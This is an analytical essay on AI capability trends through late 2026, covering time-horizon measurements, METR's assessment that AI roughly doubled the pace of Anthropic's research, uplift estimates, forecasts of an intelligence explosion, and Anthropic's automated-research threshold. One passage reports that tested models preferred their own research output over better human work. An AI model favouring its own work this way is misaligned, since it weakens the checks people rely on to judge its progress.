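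METR added longer tasks in November 2026, which extended the scale. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The horizon rose from five hours to forty, or three doublings, in about a year, which is close to one doubling every four months. Forty hours is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her later guess, but exact comparisons are unreliable because the tasks changed.

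METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes jumps harder to identify, because a jump has to show up in the horizons of individual models.

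Doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

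By METR's measurements, the time horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour a year later, and to about 12 hours the year after. It doubled roughly four times in the first year and three and a half times in the second, which looks like a slight slowdown. But nearly three of the first four doublings were in the easy stretch below half an hour, so by Fithian's reckoning the second year may have brought more progress.

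The title of a November report by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time, and some of the new ones have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of these, which involved scoring philosophical arguments. If a true discontinuity happened now, evaluators would at first see only that a model solved nearly all their tasks, and they might need months to find out how much more it could do.

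### A bend in the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of tests, so a flaw in any one of them matters less. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Two years at the faster rate add 30 points, which would have taken three years and nine months at the slower rate. By this measure, after two years AI was about a year and nine months ahead of its earlier trend, close to the result for time horizons. Both figures are approximate. Index scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and Epoch AI also estimates that progress in time horizons sped up by only 40%, rather than the 75% implied by a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four.

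Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date, on four measures of progress. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well it predicted the rest. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined score for mathematics. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for older language models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

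Reasoning models are the closest thing to a discontinuity in the general record. A single change in method improved results across a range of problems, much as Yudkowsky's account of insight would suggest. But OpenAI's lead did not last, as Hanson would have expected. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own by the following January.

The speed-up may not be general. The three measures that showed it focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and training works best. The fourth, WeirdML, is a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

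A harder problem is that the data can't distinguish a single change of pace in 2024 from an acceleration that is still going on, because several other accelerating curves fit any one measure about as well as the two straight lines do. Only a continuing acceleration would be a sign of an explosion. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would probably fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. It had not by November 2026. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has since doubled in speed suggests continuing acceleration, though for one company only.

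### When agents became useful

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he compared the newest ones to a powerful alien tool and said he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes tens of thousands of programmers reacting similarly to Claude Opus 4.5 that December. Yet the Epoch index shows only a continuation of the fast trend that winter.

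Wiblin explains the jump with the same arithmetic that Schaeffer and his co-authors used. The chance of a mistake at each step had fallen until it was quicker to hand a long job to an agent than to do it oneself. In the table, an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps completes a hundred-step job 37% of the time, and someone has to check all its work. At 0.1% it succeeds 90% of the time. Agents' usefulness jumped even though the index did not, and an expert who had judged agents by trying them in October would have had little warning.

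Revenue also suggests that AI is becoming more useful, and Todd prefers it to any benchmark because it is hard to game. By his figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

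Scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the capabilities index, but Fable scored 17 points higher when people graded the work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a far larger gap. He compared the horizons predicted from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google have published on the same models' performance in their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. His ratios imply that AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, instead of the predicted six hours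 or more. He also found that the gap widened between June and October.

However, an 80% horizon is an unreliable measure of real work. If a quarter of all requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, perhaps because they are too vague or because nobody could carry them out, the AI cannot reach 80% at any length, and its horizon is zero however capable it is. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmarks leave out much of the difficulty of ordinary work, but weaker evidence that AI's abilities are 33 times smaller than they appear.

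### The Riemann hypothesis

The most startling result of 2026 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

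People who study AI had expected to wait much longer. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by around 2050. By 2025 expectations had moved a good deal. The median expert on a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Neither forecast excluded 2026, but both put the likely date many years later. Mathematicians seldom attach dates to open problems, so their expectations are harder to check.

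No benchmark tracks progress on famous theorems, so we can't say how many years ahead of a trend the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came. But other notable results preceded it. By early July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, a result that Wiblin discusses as evidence. In October OpenAI released a proof that settles half of another Millennium Prize problem, on the quantum theory of the strong nuclear force. A committee of outside experts accepted it the following month in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). Someone who followed these results had good reason to expect more of them, but little reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in particular.

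The Riemann proof came only sixteen months after the Olympiad problem that the best models failed to solve. Of all the recent results, it fits Yudkowsky's picture best, because he places the whole range from an ordinary person to the greatest scientists on a short stretch of a much longer scale. But the advance took over a year rather than weeks, and companies published important steps along the way. Alpöge also guided the approach for much of the work, until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The immediate practical gain is probably small, since mathematicians had long been proving theorems that assumed the hypothesis was true.

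### How well forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute also holds older predictions that it can now mark. In 2022 it asked specialists and superforecasters about AI's results up to mid-2025, as part of a tournament on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

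| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Christiano's 8% was therefore typical of specialists. The superforecasters did worse on every one of these questions, although the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole tournament. An event with a probability of 20% happens one time in five, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. But both groups erred in the same direction each time, which suggests that both underestimated AI progress. Scored forecasts like these are better evidence than the anecdotes in Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay, and here they support his doubts about expert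 foresight.

More recent forecasts have been closer, and some have been too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) cites a survey whose respondents predicted that AI would reach 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of 2025. It reached 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

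Lifland and Kokotajlo were mainly grading their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which they and their co-authors had published in April 2025. For each numerical prediction, they compared actual progress with predicted progress. Overall, AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about eighteen months, and at 75% it takes sixteen.

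The results behind this average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Coding horizons kept up with the central path of the model behind the scenario, but advanced at only 66% of the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error.

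The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by grouping related predictions before combining them. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. They assessed their own predictions, though they published each one with its result so that others could check. Most of their descriptive predictions also held up, including that agents in mid-2025 would be impressive but unreliable.

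In *AI 2027*, AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. If everything from April 2025 onwards happened at 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even the 65% dates were slightly too early, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Mowshowitz, however, reads METR's November assessment of Anthropic as putting the acceleration of research several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's record for 2025 comes mostly from before that acceleration, so it is a poor test of the accelerated period, which matters most.

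Kokotajlo's own forecast moved about a year and a half earlier in a single quarter. At the start of 2026, his median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers was late 2029. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They now thought that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Because of Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also thought that a one-year horizon at 80% success would be enough, where he had previously required three years.

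## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasts like Kokotajlo's depend on how much AI already helps the people who build it. For most of 2026, outsiders had to judge this from the companies' own statements. Then Anthropic let METR study its internal records, and METR published its assessment on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

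The records covered models that Anthropic had not released. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try these models, but it learned when each one became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a company can use a new model in its own research well before releasing it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the evidence they could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

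| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The estimate also depends on how the test tasks are assumed to vary in difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the scores about equally well. METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers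 do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that means it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Nobody described a loop that runs without people, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

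### Other explanations for the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of notes begun in 2024, suggests a simpler cause. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the industry's best scores should now be rising at four times the original rate, but they are not. Each company sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

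This explanation fits the public scores well. It would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the ways it could be wrong. But the two explanations are compatible. A new training method could have started the acceleration in 2025 and help from AI could have kept it going in 2026, which is roughly what METR believes. However, a single change of method should produce a steeper line that stays straight, as OpenAI's did, while growing help from AI should make the line keep getting steeper.

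Another reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. One version that fits well has a jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could claim a jump with no change of pace. The unreleased models count against that claim, but dprkay suspects that two of them are versions of models already on the graph, which would make them weaker independent evidence than they seem.

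Nearly all these readings still show some acceleration, though they differ on how much. The scores alone cannot establish its cause.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could list what was missing, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

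METR published the graph of the index, so anyone can dispute the slope. But the redactions remove METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration, as well as its analysis of what might slow research down. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding, which may be the most important one for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion.

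METR's conduct gives some grounds for trust. It criticised the redactions even though it thought it might lose access to companies in future for doing so. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Anthropic was less open about how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and dropped a planned check of this midway through the assessment.

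Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible and points out that OpenAI, and increasingly Google, publish more detailed data about how AI performs in their own research.

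### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, it must have sped up its researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version. She estimates the uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done, in three steps.

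1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. Computing power has not sped up, so better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If each used to supply half the progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 from computing power and 1.5 from algorithms make 2. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra settles on 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
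2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so research speed grows with the square root of labour. To make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, AI must multiply labour by 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra raises her estimate to about 10.

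Cotra's tenfold uplift is equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because people in large teams slow each other down. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about twelvefold, which she finds surprisingly close to her result.

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt used almost the same definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were then making its staff even four times as productive, and wrote that he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe they were.

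Cotra's logic is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows how the second step changes with the weight given to labour (its exponent in the formula for research speed).

| Weight of labour | Uplift if algorithms improve twice as fast | Uplift if they improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| One half | 4 | 9 |
| One third | 8 | 27 |

The third step could matter even more. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples in a year, but has been improving at three times that speed for six months. Efficiency is then three times as high as it would otherwise have been. If ideas get harder to find in proportion, the same researchers now make progress only a third as fast, and making up for that takes another ninefold increase in labour, so the uplift would have to be 81 rather than 9. If algorithms have improved only twice as fast for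 those six months, the required uplift rises from 4 to 12. Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore possible, but only if the speed-up is recent or fairly modest, or if ideas get harder to find more slowly than assumed here.

The starting point is uncertain too. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which would not surprise METR, and algorithms used to supply half of it, then an uplift of about 2.6 is enough before the third step. Because the range is so wide, the match between 10 and the employees' 12 only weakly supports either figure.

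Cotra's calculation also bears on the compute bottleneck. Under the formula for strong complements, extra labour alone can at most double the speed of research. Algorithms could then improve 2.5 times as fast only if researchers also had more computing power or got more out of each experiment. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, the compute bottleneck is looser than that formula implies, but readers cannot check the case that AI is the cause.

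### What Anthropic's code output shows

Anthropic's own figures for automation have risen quickly. The company estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. In an October securities filing, it reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's new code in September. The figure had been over 80% in June, when the technology site Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited such claims and that the company had just filed to sell shares.

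A 26% share doesn't by itself imply a large speed-up. If Claude did that part of the old workload instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To reach a tenfold uplift, people would also have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast. The 90% figure describes who writes the code and doesn't measure how much more research gets done.

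Tom's Hardware also describes a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is real research work and an impressive improvement, but engineers have usually already tuned the code for an expensive training run. AlphaEvolve's discovery that cut a Google model's training time by 1% is probably a better guide to the gains available in such runs.

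The amount of code per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the increase implies about research.

Kwa supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. If code and other work combine as labour and experiments do in Cotra's second step, eight times the code is worth √8, or 2.8 times the research. An obvious objection is that the two kinds of work may combine differently. Kwa shows that this hardly matters, because researchers choose how to divide their time, and their choices reveal how much the extra code is worth to them. His model gives these results for eight times the code:

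| Can extra code make up for other work? | Coding speed per hour | Time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

In the first row, code is of limited use without other work, so researchers would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, and they spend the time saved on the rest of the job. In the last row, code is so useful that they spend more hours writing it, which accounts for part of the eightfold increase. If code and other work were perfect complements, researchers would never write more than twice as much code as before, because even instant coding would only double the time they had for everything else.

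This estimate's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Claude writes 1.8 times as many lines as a person for the same task, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and the uplift to 2.1. A colleague who read Kwa's draft suggested that much of the new code might also be nearly worthless, which would leave only about 2.5 times as much useful code and an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Any help from Claude with reading, planning or writing would add to this.

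According to the October filing, by the third quarter each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa's rule would convert that to an uplift of nearly 7, close to Cotra's estimate. This is weak evidence, because people write more code of little value when it takes almost no effort to write, and the rule was already doubtful for an eightfold increase in code.

### Feeling faster and finishing more

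The employees' figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treats it as very loose evidence, and its own research gives it good reason to.

In the 2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. It is no evidence that AI slows down Anthropic's staff now, because the models are much better and the staff have much more practice with them. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion, their figure of 12 would become 8.

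METR's later data pointed towards a real speed-up (METR, February 2026). By then the experiment had become harder to run, because many developers did not want to do tasks without AI. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

In May METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were not close to automating research. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is what METR reported six months later.

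In a 2026 study described by MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Kwa's square-root rule would predict about 67% more output from 180% more code, so it may overestimate the gain. Releases are a crude measure, since one can contain far more than another, and research code doesn't have to attract customers. Still, the study shows that much of a gain in coding can be lost before it reaches anything people use.

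Epoch AI ran a test that comes closer to research, in which models tried to do the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of employees, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, a serious fault in a system meant to check its own progress.

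METR's evaluators found a similar weakness when models failed to design a single useful new test. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works less well where success is vague or slow to appear, as it is when a researcher chooses a new direction. These findings are consistent with METR's estimate for Anthropic, because people there still choose the direction and judge the results while AI does more of the work in between. But the findings make it harder to assume that the models will soon be able to work without those people.

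### The move to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

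They combine METR's doubling and its 80% into an estimate that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They then estimate the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| The full model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing what to try keeps rising at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
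| The extra uplift from each index point keeps growing | July to December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for automation keep rising | late 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic and its staff report. The earliest date also depends on the full model, which, even with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. The date is based on only the few runs in which that speed-up happened. This is reasonable if the speed-up was just an unlikely outcome, but if the model is wrong, the runs that were kept may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

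Their forecasts have also changed direction. The group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A major reason was that the forecasters had come to expect less speed-up before full automation, and METR's estimate of that speed-up surprised them. They were right to respond to new evidence, but a forecast that moves by years because of one estimate can't be much more certain than that estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up at Anthropic were only a factor of 1.3.

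Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that other people were surprised. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, but Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz thinks that people who changed their minds in November should have taken the companies' earlier statements more seriously.

### From a doubling to an explosion

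An intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI capability to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. A one-time doubling of research speed would give a company two years of progress every year, but no further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for an explosion at about 15% more research effort for each point on the capabilities index, or about 7% using another published estimate of algorithmic progress.

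One version of the AI Futures model assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. The first two steps of Cotra's method then give an uplift of about 2 in May and about 5.8 in November, if computing power and algorithms each supplied half of the old progress. METR's fitted line for Anthropic rises about 29 points a year, or 14.5 over those six months, so each point increased the uplift by about 8%. This rough estimate is around half of the higher threshold and slightly above the lower one. It also counts only labour, and research effort grows more slowly than labour if the supply of chips holds it back.

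The uplift would also have to keep rising, but the work that people still do limits how far it can rise. If a tenth of a researcher's old workload still needs a person working at ordinary speed, the uplift cannot exceed 10, however quickly AI does the rest. On Cotra's estimate, Anthropic has already reached about that level. For the uplift to rise much further, AI would have to take over more of the work that needs the judgement Epoch AI and METR found it still lacks.

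## Whether institutions can keep pace

If AI takes over the research that still needs human judgement, people outside the AI companies will have to live with the resulting pace of AI progress. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The institutions that matter here are legislatures, regulators, courts and the rules that AI companies set for themselves.

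The argument that institutions would fall behind is that they learn mostly from failures everyone can see, and take months or years to agree on a response. They also depend on AI developers for much of what they know about the technology. This does little harm when a technology changes slowly, but an intelligence explosion would shorten the time between one level of capability and the next. A regulator who spent a year studying one system's failures might finish after the company had replaced that system several times.

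### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological development in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but the paper estimates that research effort by AI could grow 25-fold a year, because each year running a model takes a tenth as much computing power and companies have 2.5 times as much of it.

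Suppose AI and human researchers contribute equally at first. A year later AI contributes 25 times as much as people do, so their combined contribution is about 13 times what it was. After a second year it is more than 300 times. Progress would speed up by much less, since ideas get harder to find and many experiments take time, but making a century of progress in a decade requires only a tenfold speed-up.

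MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such rapid change by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In their timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test, and people walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

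The danger comes from uneven acceleration. If people also thought and talked ten times as fast, the same history would just happen sooner. AI can speed up reasoning and simulation, including much of the analysis behind a decision, such as collecting evidence, drafting a bill or comparing options. It can do far less to shorten the time people need to understand a proposal and argue over it, and it does not bring elections forward. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the same century with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

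Their comparison fits an explosion that has already spread to technology in general. A software explosion inside one company would at first produce fewer inventions, and so fewer decisions for the rest of the world to make. The urgent decisions would be about the company itself, and hardly anyone outside it would know they were urgent.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think people can leave all these problems to better AI. Some problems will arrive before anyone can trust AI to handle them, and some remedies have to be adopted early. For example, countries would need to agree to share power before one of them gains a decisive lead, because that country would then have little reason to sign.

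### A two-year law

Suppose AI makes ten years of progress in one year, which Davidson and Houlden thought possible but not likely. A legislature starts work on a law on the first day, and the law takes two years to pass and come into force. At the old pace, AI would have made two years of progress by then. Instead, it will have made eleven if progress returns to the old pace after the first year, or twenty if the fast pace continues.

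A law made during the fast year would have to pass and come into force in about ten weeks to be as up to date as an ordinary law. Legislatures also seldom start right away. If one waited six months for clearer evidence, half of the fast year would be over before anyone drafted the bill.

How much the delay matters depends on the kind of law. A duty to report serious accidents or admit inspectors makes sense for AI of almost any ability, while a list of forbidden capabilities could be obsolete before it took effect. A legislature can also pass a law before the explosion begins, if enough of its members believe an explosion is coming.

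### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies can write rules faster than legislatures can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and one of its thresholds concerns automated research. Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also treats it as met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires two things:

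- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still more acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold in a year.

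Brinsa notes that in August 2026 Anthropic still estimated the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, so it did not treat the early warning threshold as met. According to SiliconANGLE, the company was less confident of this than before. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra read METR's estimate that progress had doubled as a sign that Anthropic had passed it.

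On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company said it had decided that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

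This is fairly close to the agreed signal that Yudkowsky, in his fire alarm essay, thought would never arrive. A leading developer described a danger sign in advance and then announced that it had seen it. But it did so in a securities filing, which obliges nobody else to act.

It does not oblige Anthropic to stop either. The company's plan for this threshold includes research into security against the best-equipped attackers, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports that an outside expert reviews. It also includes detailed logs of its AI development, which the company uses AI to search for signs of trouble. Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that even attackers backed by a powerful state could not steal a model and do catastrophic harm with it. The company says it cannot commit to this alone, because if one developer paused and the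 others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

Anthropic can also revise the policy quickly. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the recent changes. The July version was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Quick revision helps when the technology moves fast, but it would also let a company relax a rule it was close to breaking.

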